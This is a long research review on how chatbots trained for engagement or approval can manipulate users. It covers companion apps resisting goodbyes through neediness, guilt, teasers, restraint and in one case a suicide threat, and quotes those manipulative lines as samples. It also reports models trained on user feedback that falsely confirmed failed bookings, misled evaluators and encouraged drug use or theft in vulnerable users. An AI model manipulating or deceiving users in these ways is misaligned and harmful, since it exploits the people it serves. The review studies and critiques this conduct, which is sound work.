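Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied reactance to a chatbot's advice. They asked 158 people to imagine situations such as planning a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told the chatbot what they intended to do, and it advised against the plan in one of three styles.

The direct style gave orders, such as "You should not buy a new larger television." The polite style gently suggested an alternative. In the third style, which the researchers call verbal leakage, the chatbot seemed to let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself. One response began, "Oh, you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle." Participants then rated the advice from 1 to 7, with these average results:

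| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

None of the styles made people very angry on average. Verbal leakage provoked about as much anger as direct orders, but people found it more persuasive. It was also clearly more surprising than the polite style, although the difference from the direct style could be due to chance.

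The participants' comments help explain these ratings. Many people in the direct group wanted nothing more to do with the chatbot, which Hirschman would call exit. One said, "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm," but admitted that the advice was correct.

Some people who got verbal leakage compared the chatbot to a sarcastic friend and appreciated that it held them accountable, but others found it rude or felt ashamed. Many in the polite group called the chatbot bland or generic, though one participant expected to engage more with a supportive, nonjudgmental chatbot.

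Cox and colleagues did not test whether irritation leads to more messages. Each conversation ended with the advice, and the study measured "engagement" by asking participants about their interest. The situations were imaginary, and the novelty of a chatbot that stumbles over its words might soon wear off. The comparison with the direct style is also imperfect, because the researchers instructed that version to leave out reasons, while the other two could include them.

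Still, the study suggests that irritation can accompany things users value, such as humor and honest disagreement. A developer who treated every annoyed message as a sign of a bad response would penalize some responses that people enjoyed. Rewarding whatever catches users' interest could cause a different problem by favoring verbal leakage over politeness. Of the participants' written answers about the polite chatbot, 33% described an intention to follow its advice, compared with 22% for verbal leakage and 11% for direct orders.

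## What happened when chatbots resisted a user's goodbye?

De Freitas and colleagues let people reply to a chatbot that might have annoyed them, which Cox and colleagues did not. They looked at the tactics companion apps use when a user says goodbye, then ran experiments in which a chatbot used those tactics on people who were about to leave. Every tactic they tested led people to send more messages. Greater enjoyment doesn't seem to explain this, but the evidence that anger does is weaker than the researchers suggest.

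### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Many people close a chatbot when they have finished, but some say goodbye first, which gives the app a chance to respond. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "gtg." They found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The figure was about 12% for Flourish, a well-being app, and for a companion from the team's earlier research on loneliness. Among the longest conversations, it rose above 50%, perhaps partly because a longer conversation offers more chances for one of the expressions to appear.

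The team then audited six companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 responses from each app in this way, and two of them sorted the responses by hand. They identified six tactics, which made up these shares of the manipulative responses:

- **Leaving too soon (34%).** The chatbot suggests that the user has hardly arrived.
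- **Neediness (21%).** The chatbot implies that it will suffer if the user goes.
- **Pressure to answer (20%).** The chatbot asks questions that demand a reply, such as why the user is leaving.
- **Teaser (16%).** The chatbot hints at something the user will miss, such as a selfie. The researchers call this FOMO, for fear of missing out.
- **Restraint (13%).** The chatbot acts as if the user cannot leave without its permission.
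- **Ignoring the goodbye (3%).** The chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing.

The shares add up to more than 100% because some responses combined tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its responses, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish used none, and the average for the other five apps is 37.4%.

The abstract of the 2025 working paper gives a figure of 43%, but the revised abstract De Freitas and colleagues used for an April 2026 talk gives "over one-third," which matches the detailed results. Some press coverage also misreported the finding. In *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*, Tangermann wrote in one place that almost half of the most popular apps use such tactics, when five of the six did.

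The audit does not show that engagement training produced the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and Character.AI advertises millions of user-written characters. A boyfriend character may grab the user's arm because someone described him as jealous. Chai's researchers had published a method for selecting responses that keep users talking, yet Chai used the tactics at the lowest rate of the five, although it may have changed its system since then. Advertising does not explain the differences well either, since Chai was one of the three apps that carried ads, along with PolyBuzz and Talkie.

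Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics. But unlike the others, it focuses on mental health, sold no paid extras at the time and belongs to a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from optimization, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. According to a blog post by msg global, a consultancy that employs one of the researchers, De Freitas has said that companies may not always realize their chatbots use these tactics.

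Role-play can bring out similar behavior in general-purpose models. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the description of a companion character and had another model play a user who tried to provoke a particular harm. Across 13 kinds of harm, including control and manipulation, the companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and 28.1% of those with seven. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke harm. But the increase suggests that De Freitas and colleagues, who recorded only the first response to a goodbye, could have missed tactics that appear later.

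### Six replies to the same goodbye

In Study 2, the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the team had built on GPT-4. The app then told them their minimum time was over and had them choose one of three goodbyes, such as "I'm going to head off now." Jessie answered with one of six lines, chosen at random. A button to end the conversation appeared, but people could keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

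The table shows what they did next, on average.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Further messages | Seconds | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 0.23 | 15.9 | 2.5 |
| Neediness | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 41.7 | 9.9 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 0.98 | 43.1 | 10.5 |
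| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55.1 | 13.8 |
| Restraint | (grabs the user's arm) "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63.3 | 16.1 |
| Teaser | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 97.8 | 17.4 |

All five tactics beat the plain goodbye on all three measures, by more than chance would explain. A developer who trained Jessie to maximize further messages would therefore teach it to avoid plain goodbyes.

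The paper's best-known claim is that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times. This refers to the number of messages after the teaser:

3.60 / 0.23 ≈ 15.7

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

People sent almost 16 times as many messages after the teaser as after the plain goodbye. The claimed figure of 14 is therefore slightly low if it means "14 times as many," but about right if it means the increase was 14 times the average after the plain goodbye. Both ratios are large mainly because people sent so few messages after the plain goodbye. The teaser added between three and four messages and about 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation.

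The size of the teaser's lead also depends on the measure. People sent more than twice as many messages after the teaser as after restraint, but wrote only 8% more words. Their messages averaged about five words after the teaser and ten after restraint. Many of the short ones probably asked Jessie to go on, as in one person's "Sure what is it?"

The extra time after restraint also varied widely between people. Its standard deviation was 125 seconds, about twice the average, so most people probably left quickly while a minority stayed for several minutes.

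The plain goodbye used for comparison closes the conversation, while the other lines invite an answer. Even a harmless question, such as whether Jessie should remember a recipe for next time, would probably have added messages. Jessie could also keep pleading once someone replied. In one conversation it asked, "Don't I matter to you at all?" The message counts reflect the rest of the exchange as well as the first line. The experiment shows that resisting a goodbye keeps people longer than accepting it does, but some of the difference may not be due to manipulation.

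The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, instead of letting them decide when to leave, and paid them $3 for the session. Some may have replied because they thought the task required it, while others may have wanted to finish and move on to the next task. The researchers paid a bonus for extra minutes but didn't mention it beforehand, so it can't have persuaded anyone to stay.

### Does anger explain the extra messages?

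After leaving the chat, participants rated how they had felt right after Jessie's reply. They used 100-point scales for anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment. De Freitas and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through something else, such as a feeling. It multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = a × b

Here, *a* is how much a tactic changed a feeling compared with the plain goodbye, and *b* is how much engagement rose with each extra point of that feeling, with the other feelings held constant. If a tactic made people angrier and angrier people sent more messages, the method attributes some of the extra messages to anger.

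For all five tactics, anger had a positive indirect effect on the number of messages and words people sent, but no detectable effect on how long they stayed. The researchers infer that angry people replied briefly to correct the chatbot and then left, as one would expect if they felt reactance.

Curiosity helped explain why people engaged more after the teaser, on all three measures. After the needy reply, the effect of curiosity was negative, perhaps because neediness put people off. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the effects of any tactic.

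These results depend on b, which is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned Jessie's replies, so a is a fair estimate of how each reply affected people's feelings, but they could not randomly assign anger. Expressive people may both report stronger feelings and write more, in which case anger would predict messages without causing them.

Participants rated their feelings only after the conversation ended, which makes the ratings even harder to interpret. Five minutes of arguing with Jessie might make someone remember being angrier than they were, and someone who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" might conclude that they must have been curious.

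The anger scale also covers only part of reactance. Participants reported whether they felt angry, aggravated or mad, but not whether they had negative thoughts or felt less free to go. The 2026 abstract refers to "reactance-based anger," but the experiment provides stronger evidence of anger than of reactance.

### Polite replies

Participants' replies also offer evidence of their motives. Two of the researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant had replied at least once after Jessie's line. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, so in most cases the additional messages came from someone who was still trying to go.

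The coders also marked whether replies were polite, curious or negative, and a conversation could fall into more than one category. Overall, 42.8% were polite, 30.5% showed curiosity and 14.8% were negative. The tactics differed considerably:

| Tactic | Polite | Curious | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | 55.3% | 10.6% | 6.4% |
| Neediness | 54.2% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Restraint | 43.5% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
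| Pressure to answer | 39.1% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Teaser | 22.4% | 100% | 4.1% |

Polite replies were more common than negative ones for every tactic, even restraint. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to talk again later: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST." Another, after repeated pleading, reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough." Some people pushed back. One answered the needy line by telling Jessie that it was going to stop existing, and added "lol."

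Politeness could therefore account for many of the extra messages that the researchers attribute to anger. Their mediation analysis could not have detected this, because participants didn't rate how obliged they felt to answer. The closest measure was a guilt scale, which covered remorse, guilt and wanting to apologize for trying to leave, but a person can say "you take care too" out of habit without feeling any of these.

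Even the teaser's perfect score for curiosity is ambiguous. When an acquaintance says they have one more thing to tell you, it's polite to ask what it is, whether or not you care about the answer. The coders would probably have counted a question asked out of politeness as curiosity.

The coding covers only people who replied, and the coders could see what those people wrote but not how they felt. The negative replies are good evidence that some people wrote back in anger. The polite replies may or may not hide more anger, since an annoyed person can still be courteous, as De Freitas and colleagues suggest some participants were.

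### More curiosity without more enjoyment

Study 3 repeated the test of the teaser with a nationally representative sample of 1,160 Americans. Participants chatted with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, then received either the teaser or a neutral farewell. The teaser again produced more messages, more words and longer conversations. The length of the chat before the goodbye made no detectable difference, so the tactic works even on people who have chatted with the bot for only five minutes. The study did not measure its effect on someone who has talked to a companion chatbot for months.

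In the 15-minute group, curiosity averaged 67.7 out of 100 after the teaser and 52.5 after the neutral farewell. Enjoyment was almost the same, at 56.8 and 57.7. The 5-minute group showed the same pattern. Because the replies were randomly assigned, this comparison is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis. It shows that the teaser made people more curious without making the prospect of more conversation more pleasant.

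Among individual participants, however, curiosity and enjoyment had a correlation of .74, so people who were more curious usually expected to enjoy themselves more. Curiosity had a detectable effect on the number of words when the researchers analyzed it alone, but not when they analyzed it together with enjoyment.

Curiosity also seems to explain only a small part of the teaser's effect. In the 15-minute group, the teaser raised curiosity by about 15 points, and the published results imply that each point went with about 0.0165 more messages:

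15.25 × 0.0165 ≈ 0.25 messages

For the 5-minute group, the figure is 0.30. If the teaser added about as many messages as it had in Study 2, curiosity accounts for less than a tenth of them. This could be an underestimate, since people cannot rate a past feeling precisely. But Jessie had said it wanted to say something, and people may have sent many of the other messages just so that it could.

The enjoyment questions also omit something important, which is whether people were glad afterward that they had stayed. They covered only whether people had thought it would be fun, pleasant or enjoyable to continue. Some participants may have liked what Jessie went on to say. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast episode about the research, describes the survey as asking people why they kept chatting, but participants rated only their feelings.

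### Which tactics make people want to quit?

A tactic that adds messages today could still drive users away later. For Study 4, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,137 people to imagine using an app called Companiona and showed them one exchange in which a user says goodbye and the chatbot answers. The manipulative lines were the same as before, but the control was now "Okay. That's all for now." Participants then rated how likely they would be to quit the app and to speak badly of it, and whether the company deserved a lawsuit, each out of 100.

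| Tactic | Intent to quit | Negative word of mouth | Deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 45.6 | 35.5 | 16.6 |
| Teaser | 43.0 | 35.6 | 17.2 |
| Leaving too soon | 47.9 | 39.2 | 16.2 |
| Pressure to answer | 60.2 | 52.0 | 20.5 |
| Neediness | 70.0 | 62.1 | 31.0 |
| Restraint | 73.8 | 67.3 | 37.4 |

Restraint drew the second-most further messages in Study 2 but did worst on every measure here. A company that trained only on further messages would favor restraint over a plain goodbye and might then lose users. If people act on their intentions, checking retention could reveal the problem. It would probably not detect the teaser, which drew the most messages and left people no more eager to quit than the control did.

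It is far from certain that people would act on these intentions. They were rating an imaginary app after reading two lines of conversation, and nobody in any of the experiments could return to Jessie another day. Participants in Study 4 also never learned what the "one more thing" was, so they couldn't be disappointed by it. The curt control may also have made the teaser look better, and the teaser might have done worse compared with the warm goodbye from Study 2.

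There is also a small risk that participants had heard about the research. A Study 2 participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where others called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive." The team recruited people for the later experiments from the same online platform.

Participants found all five tactics, including the teaser, more manipulative than the control. De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" the manipulation in a teaser, but participants did detect some. Noticing it did not make them want to leave. Across all the tactics, how manipulative a line seemed was the most consistent predictor of damage to the company, ahead of how impolite or negative it seemed.

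In the version of the abstract for an August 2026 talk, De Freitas added that "perceived manipulative intent suppresses curiosity-driven engagement" and called this a cognitive defense (event page for HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, 2026). People who suspect that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them are less likely to stay out of curiosity. The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the defense is. Such a defense would help explain why the needy line seemed to reduce curiosity in Study 2. It would also mean that a teaser works best on users who do not recognize it as manipulation.

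### How companies and other researchers have responded

Two accounts of the research, Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) and Karpas's episode, include no response from the companies in the audit. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette that apps should reconsider these tactics, or at least consider "maybe only using some of them." A post from msg global gives more specific advice, recommending that businesses favor "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over coercion and guilt. A company could follow this advice by dropping the tactics users resent and keeping the teaser.

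Other researchers treat the teaser as a fault even if nobody minds it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is a test in which an AI judge checks assistants for engagement hooks, and Jessie's teaser would fail it. The hooks include cliffhangers, such as "deliberately withholding information that could be given at once," and language that makes users feel guilty for having been away.

No independent team appears to have repeated the farewell experiments. The closest outside evidence comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, for which Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. Another woman tried to break up with a character based on a mentally ill man from a novel, and it threatened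 to kill itself. She said she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Interviews with 16 people cannot show how common such experiences are, especially since Chen and Hiniker recruited some of them because they had already posted about their relationships online. The interviews also cannot show that a company intended the behavior. The suicide threat, for example, came from a character that a user had created.

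The interviews suggest that guilt matters more in longer relationships. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that people would feel much guilt toward a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes, and they found no sign that guilt kept anyone talking. Many of Chen and Hiniker's participants had been with their companions for months, and several felt responsible for them. One woman said that after she wished her companion good morning, it would ask over and over whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did.

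## Why can engagement records not show the motive behind them?

People kept writing to Jessie out of curiosity, annoyance or politeness. Training a chatbot on how many messages they sent would lose those differences, because a message count doesn't record why someone wrote.

### Scoring three farewells

Suppose a developer rewards three of Jessie's farewell lines by the average number of further messages each one drew. This example is hypothetical, since De Freitas and colleagues did not train a model on their results. The teaser scores 3.60, the restraint line ("No, you're not going.") scores 1.59 and the plain goodbye scores 0.23. A reward model that learned these averages would rank the lines in that order, and best-of-N selection would choose the teaser whenever it was among the drafts. If the developer banned teasers, the restraint line would be the next choice, and the plain goodbye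 would be chosen only when every draft was a plain goodbye.

Selection can also make a rare behavior common. If the chatbot writes a teaser in 5% of its drafts and the reward model always ranks it first, the chance that a user sees one is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% with four drafts

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56% with sixteen drafts

The rewards would be the same whatever people's motives were, as long as they sent the same number of messages. The developer would end up with the same chatbot even if people stayed after restraint because they loved the role-play, and after the teaser because they were furious.

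### Benefit and pull

The general problem is easier to see with a little algebra. Let E be the engagement that a response earns, measured as the distance above or below the average, and suppose that

E = B + P

B is the part that comes from benefit. P is the part that comes from pull, meaning anything that keeps people talking without helping them, such as an irritating remark or a withheld secret. Assume for now that B and P are independent, that both average zero, and that both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The developer sees only E, and the best estimate of the benefit is

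expected B given E = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(P)) × E

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and measures how much a quantity differs from one response to another. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts B from E, which is the covariance of B and E divided by Var(E). Because B and P are independent, that covariance equals Var(B).

If benefit (B) has a standard deviation of 1 and pull (P) has a standard deviation of 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A response that gets five more units of engagement than average should then have about one extra unit of benefit and four of pull.

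This fraction cannot be calculated from the log. The variance of E is 5, but it would also be 5 if the two standard deviations were swapped, and the fraction would then be 0.8. The same records are therefore compatible with engagement that is mostly pull and engagement that is mostly benefit. More records would give a more precise estimate of the variance, but they would not distinguish between these two cases.

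Even at 0.2, a developer who picks the most engaging responses will, on average, pick somewhat more beneficial ones, but also ones with much more pull. If training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one Jaques and colleagues used, the ideal result raises average benefit and average pull in proportion to their variances. Pull then rises by four units for every unit of benefit. Training would leave users worse off if a unit of pull did more than a quarter as much harm as a unit of benefit does good.

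Optimization makes this worse when pull is easier to produce than benefit. A chatbot has to get the medicine right to explain someone's lab results well, but promising "one more thing" requires no medical knowledge. Benefit also tends to run out. Once the user understands the results, a better explanation adds little, but the chatbot can always ask another question, so any further gains in engagement come from pull.

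Training may also introduce new kinds of pull, which makes old estimates unreliable. If the standard deviation of P grows from 2 to 4 while that of B stays at 1, the fraction falls from 0.2 to 1/17, or about 0.06. A developer who still used the fraction measured before training would overestimate the benefit of an engaging response more than threefold.

**Correlated benefit and pull.** The formula also fails if B and P are not independent. The fraction becomes

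(Var(B) + Cov(B, P)) / (Var(B) + Var(P) + 2Cov(B, P))

where Cov(B, P) is the covariance of benefit and pull. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 as before, this gives:

| Correlation between benefit and pull | Expected benefit per unit of engagement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.8 | −0.33 |

At a correlation of −0.5, the developer can learn nothing about benefit from engagement. Below that, more engaging responses are on average less beneficial, so selecting for engagement does harm.

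A negative correlation is plausible whenever a product draws people in instead of helping them, as when a chatbot holds back half of an answer to get another message. Social media provides some evidence of this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement scored lower on quality, and some thought the relationship was strong enough to be an important problem. The paper also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

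Quality in these studies means things like informativeness or the absence of spam, not improvement in someone's life. The correlation could also be positive for some chatbots, since a funny one might hold people's attention and make good advice easier to take.

### When longer sessions are worse

Kleinberg and colleagues analyze one kind of pull in more detail, the kind that works on impulse. Their user goes through a series of items, which for a chatbot could be responses. The model has four quantities:

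- v is the average value of an item to the user's reflective side, while that side still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which then continues automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness," after foods that are hard to stop eating.

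On average, a user who opens the app gets

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants. The second covers the overrun, when the user gains nothing and loses W on every item. If the total utility would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 3 and W = 1, and a developer compares two ways of changing a product:

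| Version | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |

Both changes double the average session length, but one doubles the user's utility and the other halves it. An A/B test on session length would show no difference between them.

If the developer keeps raising p, sessions grow to six items at p = 0.8, where the user's utility reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits, so the developer would see sessions lengthen steadily and then stop suddenly, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey." They prove that when only p varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no gain.

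In the model, whether longer sessions mean lower utility depends on what the developer compares. Among versions of a product, the most engaging one can be worse than the best one for either of two reasons. It may be more moreish, meaning that it leads users to continue on impulse, or it may hold their reflective side's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without any impulsiveness, as with a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. A chatbot that sends a recipe one step at a time could have the same effect.

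Whether longer sessions with the same version are better or worse for the user depends mainly on whether p is larger than q. If p is larger, sessions get worse for the user as they get longer, at least beyond some length. They get worse from the start if an item is also worth less than twice the alternative (v < 2W). If q is larger, sessions get better with length beyond some point. A developer who sees only session lengths doesn't know p, q or v, so they can't tell which case applies.

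An angry reply fits this model loosely, since an annoyed user may answer before considering whether to leave. But the model doesn't account for resentment that lasts until the next day. It also assumes that users can estimate how much they will gain from a visit, which people trying a new kind of product may not be able to do.

### More searches from worse results

Engagement can mislead a company by rising when its product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test in which a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results.

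Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug seemed to serve both goals. The engineers could tell that the gains were misleading only because they knew about the bug. If a deliberate redesign had produced the same numbers, the team might well have considered it a success.

Kohavi and colleagues responded by splitting the number of queries into three factors:

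queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

They chose to aim for more sessions per user, on the theory that satisfied users come back. Queries per session should go down, but only if users complete their tasks, because users also make fewer queries when they give up.

A chatbot that misunderstands a request can produce the same pattern, with the user rephrasing the question several times. But fewer messages per session would be a poor goal for a companion chatbot, because many people talk to one for enjoyment, whereas few search the web for pleasure.

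### Training that finds susceptible users

Bing's bug affected everyone in the test group, but a chatbot can treat each user differently, so the average may hide harm to a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot towards responses that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. A thumbs-up is a rating, not an engagement signal, but a chatbot can get either without helping the user.

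The main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behavior in several settings. When a booking tool failed, the model told users their booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behavior, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only some did. These users had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

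A company that watched only averages could easily miss harm to a small group of users. Suppose a chatbot doubled the number of messages from 2% of its users by harming them, and nothing changed for the rest. If the affected users had previously written as much as anyone else, the average would rise by 2%, which would look like a small improvement. Standard tests might also miss the harm, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on public tests of flattery and toxicity.

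The researchers tried two main remedies. Adding examples of safe behavior did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

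These experiments show that training can find susceptible users, but not how many there are or how real people would react. The simulated users rewarded harmful responses because the researchers had set them up to do so. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, because training on longer ones was unstable.

Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which did involve real people. Chatbots trained on human feedback in that study learned to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they change people's beliefs and decisions. Researchers could run tests like these on a chatbot after training it on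 user feedback, but repeating the training with real users would be expensive and, as Williams and colleagues note, ethically difficult.

### Can users correct the system?

Users could try to steer a chatbot themselves by engaging only when it helps them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how patient they would have to be. In its model, a system can offer tempting content, which holds attention for longer, or rewarding content, which is worth more to a particular user. The user's reflective side decides whether to engage, and the impulsive side determines for how long. The system is designed to maximize engagement, and it infers each user's type from their choices.

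A user who turns down tempting content gives the system useful information, but loses whatever the content was worth. When other users' behavior strongly favors tempting content, refusing it pays off only for someone who looks ahead by more than

R / (R − A) steps

where R is the value of the rewarding content and A is the value of the tempting content. If these are worth 10 and 8, the user has to plan more than five steps ahead. If they are worth 10 and 5, two steps are enough. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting content is almost as good. Users who don't look far enough ahead simply accept what the system prefers to offer.

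Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little effort can help, such as a button that brings no direct reward when pressed. Suppose the two kinds of content are worth 10 and 8, the tempting kind holds attention twice as long, and the effort of pressing the button counts as a loss of 1 to the user. The threshold then falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Chai's retry button is roughly this kind of signal, if the company trains on it.

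These numbers illustrate a tradeoff and are not estimates for any real product. The model assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and that the system has learned how each type of user behaves. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Someone in distress may be unable to tell which responses are helping, let alone plan several steps ahead.

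The model also implies that users who feel reactance should leave without answering if they want to discourage a chatbot trained on replies, but someone in the middle of an argument doesn't want to do that.

### Would a longer horizon solve the problem?

One alternative is to reward what users do weeks later instead of whether they send another message. This should work fairly well against irritation. When Microsoft researchers deliberately made Bing's results worse, users put more effort into searching. But the resulting 2013 paper, quoted in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), reports that users "gradually lost confidence so they came back less frequently."

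Social media companies have seen similar reversals. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook turned off some of the quality measures in its ranking system for a random group of users, including one that targeted clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or sensational, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

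Reversals like these seem to be the exception. Sigerson and colleagues report that most of the 26 experts at a workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts expected more reversals in a few areas, including content quality. A chatbot's refusal to accept a goodbye is arguably a matter of quality, so it could be one of the exceptions.

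Agreement between short and long tests is limited evidence that a product benefits its users, because both tests measure use. If a product is compulsive after two weeks and still is after two months, the two tests will agree.

Long tests are also hard to run. Most tests in the industry last two weeks or less. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If chatbots are similar, Meta's seven-day tests of its AI characters would miss most of the effect on return visits. Extending a test doesn't always make the result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key measures did not shrink as a test continued.

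Some companies train on longer-term signals anyway. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest with rewards based on what users do after seeing an item, including whether they take up new interests on the site. These rewards increased engagement and retention in live tests, and Pinterest now uses them in several parts of its product.

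Rewarding retention might not discourage teasers, since Jessie's teasers didn't make people any keener to quit. If the promised "one more thing" is dull, losing a minute or two probably won't make the user abandon an app they otherwise like. A chatbot that ended each session on a cliffhanger might even increase retention, because curious users would have to come back to hear the rest.

Retention is least useful for detecting compulsion. Someone who decides every morning to delete an app but opens it again every night has a perfect retention record. Training a model on return visits would reinforce whatever brings that person back.

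Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to separate impulse from benefit using the timing of visits. In their model, each session makes further visits more likely for a while. In simplified notation, the rate of visits is

base rate + sum over past sessions of (I × e^(−at) + U × e^(−bt))

Here t is the time since a session, I is the boost from impulse and U is the boost from utility. The model assumes that a is larger than b, so the effect of impulse fades faster. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, data on visits and on what users saw are enough to tell the two effects apart. Their method also worked on simulated data.

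Agarwal and colleagues' method for inferring motives from behavior depends on an assumption about how each motive affects behavior. It treats a lasting effect as a sign of utility, so it would count a lasting compulsion as a benefit. They acknowledge that they do not model long-term addictive behavior.

### The case for return visits

The best defense of retention is that people with real alternatives leave products that don't help them. OpenAI makes a similar argument when it says that people whom ChatGPT helps will choose to subscribe "for the long haul." A subscriber has to keep paying, and can cancel or try a competitor. Coming back the next day is also more deliberate than replying to a chatbot that has just objected to a goodbye.

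Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this defense. In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so a user who returns must expect to gain from it. The number of users therefore provides information that session length does not. A change that makes sessions longer but drives some people away has probably made the product more moreish, while a change that increases both session length and the number of users is more likely to be a real improvement.

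In this model, a return visit shows only that the user expects to be at least as well off as they would be doing something else. In the version with p just under 0.8, the user stays for almost six items per session and gains almost nothing. The alternatives can also get worse. If someone sees less of their friends because they spend their evenings with a companion chatbot, W falls and they have more reason to open the app, so their retention would rise while their life got worse.

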